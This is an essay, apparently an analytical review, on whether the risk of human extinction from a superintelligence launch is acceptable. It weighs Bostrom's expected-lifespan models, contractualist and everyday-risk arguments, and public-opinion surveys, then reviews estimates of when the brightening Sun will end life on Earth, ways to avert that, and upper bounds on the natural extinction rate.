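One reader objected that Bostrom's simplest model values a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people as highly as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone, if the catastrophe probability can stand for the share of people killed. Without a launch, eight billion people with 40 years left each have 320 billion years of life left in total. A launch with a 3% chance of giving all of them 1,400 years has an expected total of 336 billion years, which is 3% of 11,200 billion. A launch that is certain to kill 97% leaves 240 million survivors with 1,400 years each, which is also 336 billion. The totals match because the model multiplies 1,400 by (1 − *x*), and the result is the same whether (1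 − *x*) is the chance that everyone lives or the share of people who do.

Equal exposure to risk can't be what makes the gamble more acceptable than the killing, because the killing also exposes everyone equally if a random draw picks the survivors. Each person then has a 97% chance of dying and a 3% chance of 1,400 years, as in the gamble, for an average of 42 years instead of 40. The reader added that the draw could select whole families and groups of friends, so that survivors would not lose everyone they loved. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the killing is less bad, because 240 million survivors could rebuild, whereas the gamble would most likely leave nobody.

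Bostrom replied that his formula shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models include factors that the simplest one omits. The reader answered that the same problem arises in the later models at lower levels of risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 32%. If that figure is read as a fraction of the population, the launch certainly kills about 2.6 billion people so that the others can live longer.

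Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technological progress continue, even if the consequences were the same. That is plausible, but it is awkward for someone defending a launch, because a company that launches a superintelligence does more than let progress continue. If it matters how people die as well as how many die, then it should also matter that the developer creates the danger from the launch but not the danger from illness.

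His other reply was that a random draw gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians care about. This has some force, but the dead would have lost their 40 years in either case, and it would hardly console them that no one else got more. A better explanation is that the killing takes some people's lives to benefit others. In the gamble, either everyone gains or everyone loses, so nobody benefits from anyone else's death. Mountaineers may agree to attempt a route on which they will all live or all die, but they may not throw most of the party off the mountain to save the rest. Sharing the risk matters morally in the first case mainly because the climbers chose to share it. If their guide had drugged them and carried them up, the fact that he was in equal danger would be little comfort.

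### What people could reasonably reject

Finneron-Burns's contractualism offers another way to distinguish extinction by AI from extinction by the Sun. If the Sun ended humanity and nobody could have stopped it, the deaths would wrong no one, because the Sun does not act on principles that people could reject. Launching an AI is something a developer does, and the people it might kill have a very strong reason to reject any principle that permits the launch.

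A strong reason to reject a principle can still be outweighed by someone else's reason to accept it, as when people kill in self-defence. Finneron-Burns discusses a character in Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* who sets out to kill humanity for the sake of the environment. Even if he needed to do this to live a fulfilling life, she thinks his reason would surely weigh less than other people's reasons not to be killed. A woman dying of cancer has a far better reason than his for wanting superintelligence, since her life may depend on it. Contractualists therefore have to compare her complaint about a ban with other people's complaints about a launch. They usually compare complaints one person at a time instead of adding them up, so they can't settle the question by citing the 170,000 people who die each day or the eight billion whom a launch might kill.

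Whether someone can reasonably object to an imposed risk depends partly on whether the risk is judged before or after the outcome is known, and contractualists disagree about which is right. If a twenty-year-old with 60 years left faces a launch with a 20% risk of killing him, he can expect 1,120 years on average beforehand, so he has little reason to object if he cares only about living longer. But if the launch fails, he dies at twenty and gets nothing in return. Even beforehand, he may have other reasons to object, such as that a company is risking his family's lives as well as his own. Contractualism can count those reasons, but it doesn't automatically forbid every risky launch.

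Finneron-Burns does not think the difference between causing extinction and allowing it matters much here. If people could easily deflect an asteroid and did nothing, its victims could reject a principle that permitted inaction. So the contractualist case against a reckless launch doesn't need the distinction between killing and letting die. But by the same reasoning, dying people could have a serious complaint if others held back a cure for no good reason. Beard and Kaczmarek would add the claims of people who might never be born, which would count further against a launch that risked extinction.

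### Everyday risks

Decker argues that opponents of AI who appeal to duties and rights cannot object to imposed risk without hypocrisy. People may run someone over while driving to work, pass on the flu when they stop to talk, or might even catch an illness while playing outside that wipes out humanity. He concludes that raising other people's risk of death can't be wrong in itself. In his view, anyone who argues about how large a risk is acceptable has conceded that only consequences matter.

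He is right that nobody could live by a ban on all imposed risk, and Häggström agrees. Häggström would not object if the taxi driver attempted a manoeuvre with a 10^−30 chance of killing him. He also accepts that crossing a street has some tiny chance of leading to a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 contributed to the First World War. But people can care about the size of a risk without thinking that only consequences matter. Most people think one may break a lunch date to save a life but not to watch a film, and they can still consistently believe that promises matter in themselves.

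Driving also involves more agreement than Decker suggests. Drivers expose each other to danger, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. Elected governments set speed limits and require licences, which resembles the collective consent Häggström wants for AI. Drivers or their insurers also pay when they injure someone, whereas a company that caused human extinction could not compensate anyone.

The size of the risk matters too. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths, and a 1% chance amounts to 80 million. Häggström takes the first figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large losses. That doubt has much less force at 1% or 10%, which are probabilities that patients and insurers deal with routinely.

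Häggström borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the highest extinction risk that a person would accept from AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2% in 2023, partly because he hoped that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't state his own figure but puts it far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system. He also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, a company could stay within Aaronson's limit each time, but humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%.

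### Deaths that a refusal would leave

A ban on superintelligence would also affect people who had not agreed to it. Nobody has asked the roughly 62 million people who will die this year whether they would rather wait for a safer system. Stopping a company from building superintelligence may be worse than letting people die, because it blocks someone else's attempt to help. A man who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns bears much of the responsibility for the death, even though he didn't push the swimmer in.

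Whether it is wrong to block a rescue depends on what the rescue would do to other people. Police may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, even if the patient dies as a result. A terminally ill patient has a strong claim to an untested drug if it risks only her own life, but a much weaker one if it might kill everyone in the city. The dying can reasonably demand that others accept a small risk for their sake, and it would be callous to refuse them over a one-in-a-billion chance, but they can't reasonably demand that everyone else accept a 10% chance of being killed.

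### Whether people would accept the trade

Since Decker bases ethics on what people would agree to, much depends on his claim that everyone now alive would accept "some risk of death in exchange for immortality". That may well be true if the risk is very small, but he defends developing AI even if the risk is substantial. He points out that people take small risks every day for lesser pleasures. But they mostly choose those risks for themselves, and agreeing to risk your own life is different from agreeing to a gamble that could also kill your children. Bostrom thinks few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death, and that they might still refuse if offered an extra $10,000. Superintelligence might offer a much larger benefit, so the coin toss is only weak evidence against Decker, but it suggests that people are more cautious than they would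 be if they cared only about their expected years of life.

The most detailed survey evidence comes from the United States, where Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) polled 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The survey described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. When asked about particular benefits and risks, 58% said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop it, and 66% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to.

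Many people evidently accepted both reasons, so the pollsters' separate question about what developers should do is more informative. Only 16% thought superhuman AI should go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% wanted development only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. It is hard to cite the survey as support for a permanent ban, because this second group might well accept superhuman AI once those conditions were met.

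Respondents who knew more about what current AI can do were more worried about extinction. Among those who scored highest on a test of this knowledge, 79% called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. The two groups also differed in age and education, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. But the result gives little support to the idea that people would accept the risk if they understood the technology better.

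The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, is not neutral. Its report, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), put support for fast, unregulated development at only 5%. Transformer reported that, in the month it released the results, the institute also organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". The survey's description of benefits and risks was fairly balanced, but respondents were also told that the jump from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only weeks, which could have made them more nervous.

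A smaller set of online polls found an even sharper contrast. In *my hobby running deranged surveys*, 66% of American respondents said they would choose to "live forever in perfect health and youth" if they could change their minds later, while 14% said no. Only 6% said building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% said it was a bad one. Each poll had a few hundred respondents and used a polling company that the author was not free to name, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the Bryson Gillette figures, but the gap is far too large for sampling error to explain. This suggests that people who want to live longer don't necessarily support building superintelligence.

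Neither survey had respondents weigh a stated chance of death against a stated benefit. Some may have opposed superintelligence because they doubted it would cure anything or worried about their jobs. Kruger's *Should we build ASI* comes closer to Decker's question. Visitors to the website vote on whether to build a system with a 90% chance of utopia, in which people live as long as they want, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. In the scenario, developers build it only if a majority votes yes. But the site's visitors are not a random sample, and no real developer could guarantee those odds.

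Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, and people in poorer countries, who have more to gain from better medicine, might answer differently. Bostrom adds that people's stated preferences can differ from their interests, for instance if they misjudge how risky AI is or how good life afterwards would be. Even if that is true, a doctor who thinks a patient has misunderstood an operation has to explain it again rather than go ahead. Häggström calls it paternalism to override people's preferences on the grounds that they are confused about what they really want. He isn't against all paternalism, but he objects to a kind that might kill everyone it is meant to help.

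## When the Sun will end life on Earth, and whether that end can be avoided

The argument for discounting AI risk starts from the premise that humanity will end with or without AI. The best-known evidence is the Sun, which astronomers agree will make Earth uninhabitable if nobody intervenes. They disagree about when, and some have worked out ways to prevent it.

### Why the Sun is getting brighter

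The Sun shines because hydrogen in its core fuses into helium. Four hydrogen nuclei make one helium nucleus, so fewer particles remain to hold up the layers above. The core therefore contracts, heats up, and fuses its remaining hydrogen faster. Schröder and Smith (2008), in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, calculate that the Sun began with about 70% of its present brightness and now gains about 1% every 110 million years, which is far too slow to explain the global warming of the past century.

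In about five billion years the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core and start to swell into a red giant. Life on Earth's surface will end long before that, because even a modest increase in sunlight can change the climate drastically. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that causes further warming. Schröder and Smith expect the oceans to start evaporating once the Sun is about 10% brighter, roughly a billion years from now. Some of the vapour will rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light will split it, letting the hydrogen escape into space. Climate scientists call this a moist greenhouse. In a runaway greenhouse, warming and evaporation reinforce each other so strongly that the oceans disappear much faster.

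### Starvation or heat

Plants may die out before the oceans disappear, because of the carbonate-silicate cycle. This cycle has helped keep Earth's temperature fairly steady while the Sun brightened by more than 40%. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, and rain dissolves some of it and carries it to the ground, where it reacts with silicate rocks. Rivers wash the products into the sea, where shell-building organisms turn them into calcium carbonate, which settles on the seabed. Moving tectonic plates drag this material into the mantle. There, heat turns it back into silicate rock and frees the carbon dioxide, which returns to the air through volcanoes.

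Rocks weather faster in a warmer climate, and this weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet again. The cycle takes half a million years, according to *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026).

As the Sun brightens, rock weathering should hold temperatures down by removing more and more carbon dioxide from the air. If weathering responds strongly to temperature, the planet will stay cool but plants will run out of the carbon dioxide they need for photosynthesis; if it responds weakly, they will have enough carbon dioxide but eventually overheat. Either way, the animals that depend on plants will die too.

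### From 100 million years to nearly two billion

Lovelock and Whitfield (1982), in *Life span of the biosphere*, calculated that carbon dioxide, now above 400 parts per million, would fall to 150 within 100 million years. Most plants use C3 photosynthesis, which was thought to fail at about that level, so Lovelock and Whitfield treated that as when the biosphere would end.

Ten years later, Caldeira and Kasting (1992), in *The life span of the biosphere revisited*, pointed out that some plants need much less carbon dioxide. Maize and sugar cane, for example, use C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf and can work with around 10 parts per million in the air. Using this lower limit and a better treatment of the greenhouse effect, they concluded that plants could survive for at least another 0.9 billion years if carbon dioxide was the limiting factor, or 1.5 billion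 if heat was.

Most studies over the next three decades gave figures between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years. Many reused Caldeira and Kasting's climate model or weathering assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, changed three of those assumptions. Recent data suggest that weathering responds much less to temperature than earlier studies assumed. If nothing else changes, ten degrees of warming raises the rate of weathering by less than 40% with the newer value, compared with a rough doubling with Caldeira and Kasting's. Graham and colleagues also lowered the minimum carbon dioxide plants need from 10 to 2.9 parts per million, and raised the maximum temperature they can survive from 50 °C to 65 °C. The lower carbon dioxide limit alone raises the 1992 estimate from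 0.9 to 1.3 billion years. If weathering does respond weakly to temperature, plants last for 1.6 to 1.86 billion years and then die of heat.

Part of the extra time comes from the plants themselves. Their roots and decaying plant matter add carbon dioxide to the soil, which speeds up weathering. When plants start to die off, weathering slows, so carbon dioxide in the air stops falling and rises again for a while, which helps the remaining plants survive.

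The 65 °C limit is generous. It comes from a grass that grows on geothermally heated ground and stayed healthy for weeks with its roots at that temperature for ten hours a day, but only with the help of a fungus that carried a particular virus. A planet that averaged 65 °C day and night would be much harsher. But using the old limit of 50 °C shortens the estimate by only a few hundred million years.

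Two of these researchers and a colleague then looked for processes that might shorten it again. In *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot 2025), they added the weathering of rock on the ocean floor. If that weathering responds strongly to temperature, plants die out about 300 million years sooner, and starvation again becomes the likely cause.

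They also varied volcanic output at random, while assuming strong seafloor weathering. When the variations were small, plants died out within 800 million years in fewer than 1% of the simulations. With the largest variations, this happened in 84%, partly because volcanic output often fell almost to zero. Those variations were bigger than any in the geological reconstructions that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison. But the level of variation that best matched the reconstructions also killed off plants early in a sizeable share of simulations, so the longer estimate is less secure than the paper's title suggests.

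All these studies used simple climate models, which treat the Earth as a single point or divide it along one dimension. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional model that calculates winds, clouds and ice across the globe. It generally showed less warming under a brighter Sun than the simpler models did. They considered two extreme cases. In the first, weathering is strong enough to hold the average temperature at today's 15 °C, however little carbon dioxide that leaves in the air. In the second, carbon dioxide stays at 400 parts per million and the planet heats up.

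| Response of weathering to heat | What ends plant life | Time from now |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Carbon dioxide falls below 10 parts per million, the traditional limit | 1.35 billion years |
| Strong | It falls below 2.9 parts per million, the limit used by Graham and colleagues | 1.64 billion years |
| Strong | It falls below 1 part per million, a tentative limit for cacti and water plants | 1.84 billion years |
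| Weak | The average temperature passes 50 °C | 1.68 billion years |
| Weak | The average temperature passes 65 °C | 1.87 billion years |

The limit of 1 part per million is partly a guess. Some cacti and related plants can reuse the carbon dioxide they breathe out, and some water plants can take up dissolved carbon, but there are few laboratory data on how little carbon dioxide either could survive on. The simulations also cover only particular moments and do not calculate weathering. The true course probably lies between the two extremes.

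A larger uncertainty is how long the oceans will last. In an earlier version of the model that Haqq-Misra and Wolf used, Earth stays habitable for about 2.1 billion years. But they also cite a three-dimensional model, published in 2013, in which the runaway greenhouse starts after 1.1 billion years. If the 2013 model is right, the oceans will boil away before plants reach any of the limits in the table. The round figure of a billion years is therefore still a sensible, slightly cautious estimate of when life on Earth will naturally end.

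### Earlier limits for animals and people

Animals may run out of oxygen before the last plants die. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, ran a model of Earth's chemistry and climate about 400,000 times with different assumptions. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended close to present conditions and continued those into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above a hundredth of its present level for 1.08 billion years, give or take 0.14 billion. It stayed above a tenth for 1.05 billion years, so the collapse is quick once it begins. People would suffocate well before oxygen fell to a tenth.

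In Ozaki and Reinhard's model, oxygen declines mainly because temperatures rise and plants starve for lack of carbon dioxide. The model assumes that weathering responds fairly strongly to heat. If the response is as weak as Graham and colleagues believe, plants would probably keep producing oxygen for longer.

Mammals could face mass extinction much sooner. In about 250 million years, the Sun will be about 2.5% brighter and the continents will have merged into a supercontinent, Pangea Ultima, with most of its land far from the sea's cooling effect. In *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly*, Farnsworth and colleagues (2023) expect carbon dioxide levels between 410 and 816 parts per million by then, and conclude that the heat will probably cause a mass extinction of mammals. Only 8% of the land might still be habitable for them, according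 to Scimex's *If climate change doesn't get us, the supercontinent will*. The researchers warn that a different arrangement of the continents could change the result.

This limit applies to mammals that live outdoors without technology. People already live in very hot places with air conditioning, and 8% of Earth's present land is somewhat larger than Europe. A supercontinent might make human life miserable and greatly reduce the population, but it need not cause extinction.

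*Eventually, all life on Earth will be destroyed by the sun* reports that Elon Musk, in a Fox News interview in May 2025, estimated that about 450 million years remain "before it gets so hot that life is impossible". That is later than the date for the supercontinent, but slightly earlier than the most pessimistic estimates made since 1992 for when plants will die out, which are around 500 million years.

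The exact date when the Sun will end life on Earth hardly affects his case for settling Mars, which he called "life insurance for life collectively". Even 450 million years is about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, so the Sun is no reason to hurry. Dangers that could strike at any time, such as a large asteroid, would be a better reason.

### Whether the red giant will swallow Earth

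Long after life on the surface has ended, the Sun will swell to more than 200 times its present size. Whether it will swallow Earth depends on two opposing effects. The swollen Sun will lose a lot of mass as gas streams away, which will weaken its gravity and let the planets drift outwards. But Earth's gravity will raise a slight bulge on the Sun, as the Moon raises tides on Earth. Because the Sun will hardly rotate by then, the bulge will lag behind Earth and pull the planet inwards.

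In Schröder and Smith's calculation, the Sun loses a third of its mass and swells to a radius 1.2 times Earth's present distance from it. If mass loss were the only effect, Earth would move out to 1.5 times its present distance and escape. But tides nearly cancel this movement and then reverse it, and the Sun engulfs Earth about 7.6 billion years from now. They tried other plausible values for the mass loss and the tides, and Earth was engulfed every time. Earth would survive only if three uncertain quantities were all at the favourable end of their ranges.

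Esseldeurs, Mathis and Decin (2026), in *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases*, reach the opposite conclusion, mainly because they calculate weaker tides. Earlier studies used simplified formulas for the friction that makes the bulge lag, whereas they calculated it from the internal structure of giant stars. In their model, Earth survives both the Sun's first expansion and its second. With an older tidal formula in the same model, Earth survives only the first.

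The outcome also depends on how fast the Sun loses mass during the second expansion, which is poorly known. Esseldeurs and colleagues used L2 Puppis as a guide, a giant star that probably started out with nearly the same mass as the Sun. Two published measurements of its mass loss differ by a factor of about 80. Earth would survive comfortably at the higher rate, but the lower rate falls in a range where their model gives no clear answer. Pairs of giant stars also seem to affect each other's orbits more strongly than current theory predicts, so the real tides may be stronger and Earth's chances worse. Esseldeurs and colleagues consider survival likely but say the question is still open.

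The prospects for life on Earth are the same whether or not the planet survives the Sun's first expansion. At the peak of that expansion, the Sun will be more than 2,700 times as bright as it is now, and Earth, if it still exists, will be molten rock. The dispute matters only to someone who hopes to keep using the planet for that long, and moving it would be the safer choice for them.

### Shading the Earth

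The easiest response to a brighter Sun would be to block some of its light. Scientific American's article suggests starting with reflective particles in the stratosphere, like those left by volcanic eruptions. A longer-lasting method is to put sunshades at the point between Earth and the Sun where an object can keep pace with Earth. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) describes using millions of small shades to block 1.8% of the sunlight. At the present rate, that would offset about 200 million years of brightening. Offsetting a billion years would require blocking about 9%, and two billion years about 17%.

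Shades that held sunlight constant would keep Earth cool and also largely remove this cause of starvation, since carbon dioxide falls mainly because the brighter Sun speeds up weathering. The brightening also seems to cause the loss of oxygen. When Ozaki and Reinhard repeated their simulations with a Sun of constant brightness, the long-term decline in oxygen vanished.

People would have to maintain the shades for as long as they wanted to live on Earth, and the danger from a failure grows with the amount of light the shades block. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, imagines a shade that hides the Sun completely, while fusion reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere supply artificial sunlight. He concedes that if the shade failed during the red giant phase, everything on Earth would die within hours, and he proposes keeping a spare on the Moon.

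### Moving the Earth

The alternative is to move Earth further away as the Sun brightens. Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams (2001), in *Astronomical engineering*, propose steering an icy body more than 100 kilometres across so that it passes just in front of Earth. The body's gravity would pull Earth forward and widen Earth's orbit slightly. The body would then fly past Jupiter to regain the energy it had lost, so the energy to move Earth would ultimately come from Jupiter. One pass every 6,000 years, or about a million in all, would bring Earth to 1.5 times its present distance from the Sun. In 6.3 billion years, when the Sun is 2.2 times as bright as today, Earth would receive about as much sunlight there as it does now.

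Korycansky and colleagues call the idea "almost alarmingly feasible", since it needs far less energy than moving life to another star. It is also extremely dangerous, because a collision would wipe out everything larger than bacteria. The body would pass roughly 10,000 kilometres from Earth's centre and would have to arrive within 10 to 100 seconds of the planned time. If each pass had a one-in-a-million chance of collision, the chance of at least one collision over a million passes would be about 63%. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk on each pass would have to be below one in 100 million. Earth would probably also lose the Moon, unless some of the passes were used to bring it along.

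Harry replaces the single large body with a continuous stream of oxygen from Jupiter. About 120,000 tonnes would fly past Earth every second for 100 million years. The stream would be so thin that, by his estimate, it would strike the atmosphere with no more energy than a thunderstorm if it were badly aimed. It would move Earth to only 1.2 times its present distance from the Sun, which he thinks is enough to escape the red giant.

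### Removing mass from the Sun, or leaving it

Lighter stars burn more slowly, so people could also slow the Sun's brightening by removing some of its mass. *Lazarus Stars* (2022) calculates that if this began today and kept the sunlight reaching Earth constant, the Sun could burn hydrogen for six billion years longer. In a method Harry describes, mirrors made from less than 1% of the planet Mercury would focus sunlight on a small patch of the Sun's surface until gas escaped into space. His simulation removes 13% of the Sun's mass over about five billion years and keeps Earth in the habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet can have liquid water, for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. But the Sun burns hydrogen for only 0.4 billion years longer, far less than in *Lazarus Stars*. Harry also doubts that anyone could keep so many mirrors from colliding for that long.

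The remaining option is to leave Earth. By the time the hydrogen in the Sun's core runs out, the habitable zone will have moved outwards to include the orbit of Mars, so Musk's plan to settle Mars has some long-term merit. At the height of the red giant phase, however, the habitable zone will lie beyond Neptune. The astronomer Avi Loeb, writing in Scientific American, therefore prefers a giant artificial habitat that can change its distance from the Sun as the Sun's brightness changes. He proposes later sending copies of Earth's life to other stars.

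Schröder and Smith object that such "life rafts" would have room for only a small fraction of humanity and very few other species, whereas moving Earth would save the whole biosphere. This is a serious objection if the aim is to save everyone, but a species survives if any viable group of its members does, so even an unfair and incomplete evacuation would prevent human extinction.

### An end that is certain only if nobody acts

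The evidence about the Sun shows that life on Earth will end if nobody intervenes, and that is as firm as any forecast about the distant future can be. It doesn't show the much stronger claim that humanity will come to an end whatever happens, just as the certainty that an unmaintained wooden house will rot doesn't show that every wooden house will. To establish the stronger claim from the Sun alone, one would have to show that shading Earth, moving it, changing the Sun and leaving Earth will all fail.

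These projects might fail, since nobody has built any of them and several would need institutions that lasted far longer than any in history. But none of them seems to break a law of physics, and there is an enormous amount of time to work on them. If it took a million years to develop a reliable sunshade, 99.9% of a billion-year deadline would remain. It would be rash to claim either that people will succeed or that they can't.

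Civilisation might collapse long before it could carry out such projects. Loeb himself expects it to disappear "as a result of self-inflicted wounds" long before the Sun becomes a threat. If he is right, the Sun is irrelevant to the argument, because something else would have ended humanity first. And if the most likely cause is something people do to themselves, that is a reason to be more careful with technologies such as AI.

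An AI catastrophe that wiped out humanity this century could also end any chance of protecting the rest of life on Earth from the Sun. As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species on Earth that could ever build a sunshade. If they died out and nothing else capable of building one took their place, the Sun would eventually sterilise the planet, even though people might have prevented it.

Superintelligence might well help humanity survive the Sun, but that is little reason to accept the risk of building it soon. Even if people had to be ready for the supercontinent in 250 million years, waiting a thousand years for safer AI would use only 0.0004% of that time.

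Escaping the Sun would not let humanity live for ever, because other stars will burn out too, as Handfield pointed out in his discussion of Lenman. The smallest last longest, and *Lazarus Stars* estimates that people could keep some of them burning for many trillions of years by removing mass. Harry calculates that the hydrogen and helium in the solar system's giant planets could light Earth for about nine million billion years, and for vastly longer if people could collect interstellar gas. All of these supplies are finite, so on present physics a civilisation that keeps using energy will eventually run out, although nobody can be sure that today's theories hold over such long periods.

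Humanity will probably end at some point, even if it survives the Sun making Earth uninhabitable. But the unavoidable end is much further away than the one usually cited. If it came in ten trillion years, it would be ten thousand times as far away as the loss of Earth's oceans.

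## How likely natural extinction is in any one year

Life on Earth has about a billion years before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, but an asteroid, an eruption or a disease could end humanity much sooner. If such disasters were likely, the case for accepting some risk from AI would be stronger, because humanity would have less future to lose and AI might protect humanity from them. Earlier calculations in this debate used Ord's natural extinction rate of about one in a million per year. The main evidence that the rate is low is that humanity has survived so far.

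*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humanity has already survived to put an upper bound on the rate of natural extinction. People have lived through every natural hazard so far, including any that nobody has discovered. Another method is to list the hazards and add up the chance that each one kills everybody, but those chances are very uncertain and the list might omit an undiscovered hazard.

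### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 195,000 years ago, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues round to 200,000. If the yearly extinction rate *μ* is constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−200), which is effectively zero, so the true rate must be lower than 1 in 1,000.

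To find out how much lower, one can choose a survival chance *L* that would be surprisingly small and solve for the rate that produces it:

*μ* = ln(1/*L*)/*t*.

With *L* at 10%, *μ* is 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. With *L* at one in a million, *μ* is 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore have modest confidence that the rate is below 1 in 87,000 and are almost certain that it is below 1 in 14,000.

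The longer the record of human survival, the lower the ceiling it puts on the yearly chance of natural extinction. The record could start with fossils from Morocco that are about 315,000 years old, though their skulls look more primitive than those of modern humans. It could also start when the ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals separated, or when the genus *Homo* first appeared.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate that leaves a 10% chance of surviving | Yearly rate that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
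|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The figure for the whole genus is the easiest to question because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years. Following only the line that survived makes extinction look less likely than it was for a typical species. The figure of 1 in 87,000 is more reliable because it is based only on *Homo sapiens*.

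These numbers are upper bounds, not estimates. A species with a yearly extinction risk of one in a million would have an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years, and one with a risk of one in a billion would have a 99.98% chance. Humanity's survival is unsurprising at either rate, so we can't use it to judge which is closer to the truth. The 10% in the table doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the rate is as high as 1 in 87,000. That probability also depends on how plausible such a rate seemed before we looked at the record.

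Even if the rate varied, the same formula limits its average. But the argument requires that natural risk today be no higher than that average. People now live on every continent and number in the billions, which should make the species harder to wipe out than when it consisted of scattered bands in Africa.

### Other species and known hazards

To test the upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether similar species had died out much faster, or disasters capable of killing everyone happen more often, than the limit implies.

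The highest cited fossil estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. Another estimate is 0.4, or 1 in 2.5 million. Humans might do better than a typical mammal because they eat almost anything and live almost anywhere, although large bodies and long generations sometimes go with a higher risk. Species more closely related to humans fared somewhat worse than most mammals. The median species of hominin (the human branch of the apes) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk of extinction was constant over time, those medians correspond to yearly rates of about 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Some of these species probably died out because of competition from modern humans, so even these rates may overstate the danger from nature alone.

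Most known natural hazards are far too rare to exceed the upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction. An asteroid at least a kilometre across hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, and one at least five kilometres across about once in six million. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that geologists link to several mass extinctions, happen once every 20 to 30 million years. Nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are rarer still. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions, including the five major ones, in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

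Supervolcanoes are the exception. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, about five times as often as the 1-in-87,000 ceiling would allow if each one caused human extinction. But at that rate, *Homo sapiens* has survived roughly a dozen. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers once thought it nearly wiped out humanity, but archaeologists have since found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. Most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. Another supereruption could be terrible, but it probably wouldn't cause human extinction.

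### Only survivors can look back

Any species that studies its own past will find that it has survived so far, even if its chances of surviving were poor. Humanity's long survival might therefore be due to luck rather than a low risk of extinction.

The worry is reasonable, but it proves less than it seems to. Suppose that a new species has to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before it can date its own fossils, and that it is equally likely to reach that stage in any year. If extinction were very likely, nearly all of the few species that reached the stage would have done so quickly, because the slow ones would have died out first, and so they would look back on a short history.

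Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an example with a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 and a yearly chance of one in a million of reaching the further stage. A species that reached that stage would typically have taken about 1,000 years. Humans have existed for 200,000 years, which would be extremely unlikely if the extinction rate were that high, even allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe their past.

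The correction can be worked out exactly. However slowly observers tend to appear, the chance of seeing a record of at least *t* years, given that there is someone to see it, never exceeds

(1 + *μt*)e^(−*μt*).

Setting this to 10% raises the ceiling from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. Setting it to one in a million raises the stricter ceiling from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. Selection therefore weakens the evidence, but it raises each ceiling by less than a factor of two.

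The result depends on early observers being possible. If science always took exactly 195,000 years to develop, every species that developed it would have survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years of humanity's survival would be informative. The ceiling on the yearly risk would then rise to about 1 in 2,200. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried models in which several steps have to happen in order, or the chance of the decisive step grows over time. These models approach the fixed schedule only if the chance of observers appearing within 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion.

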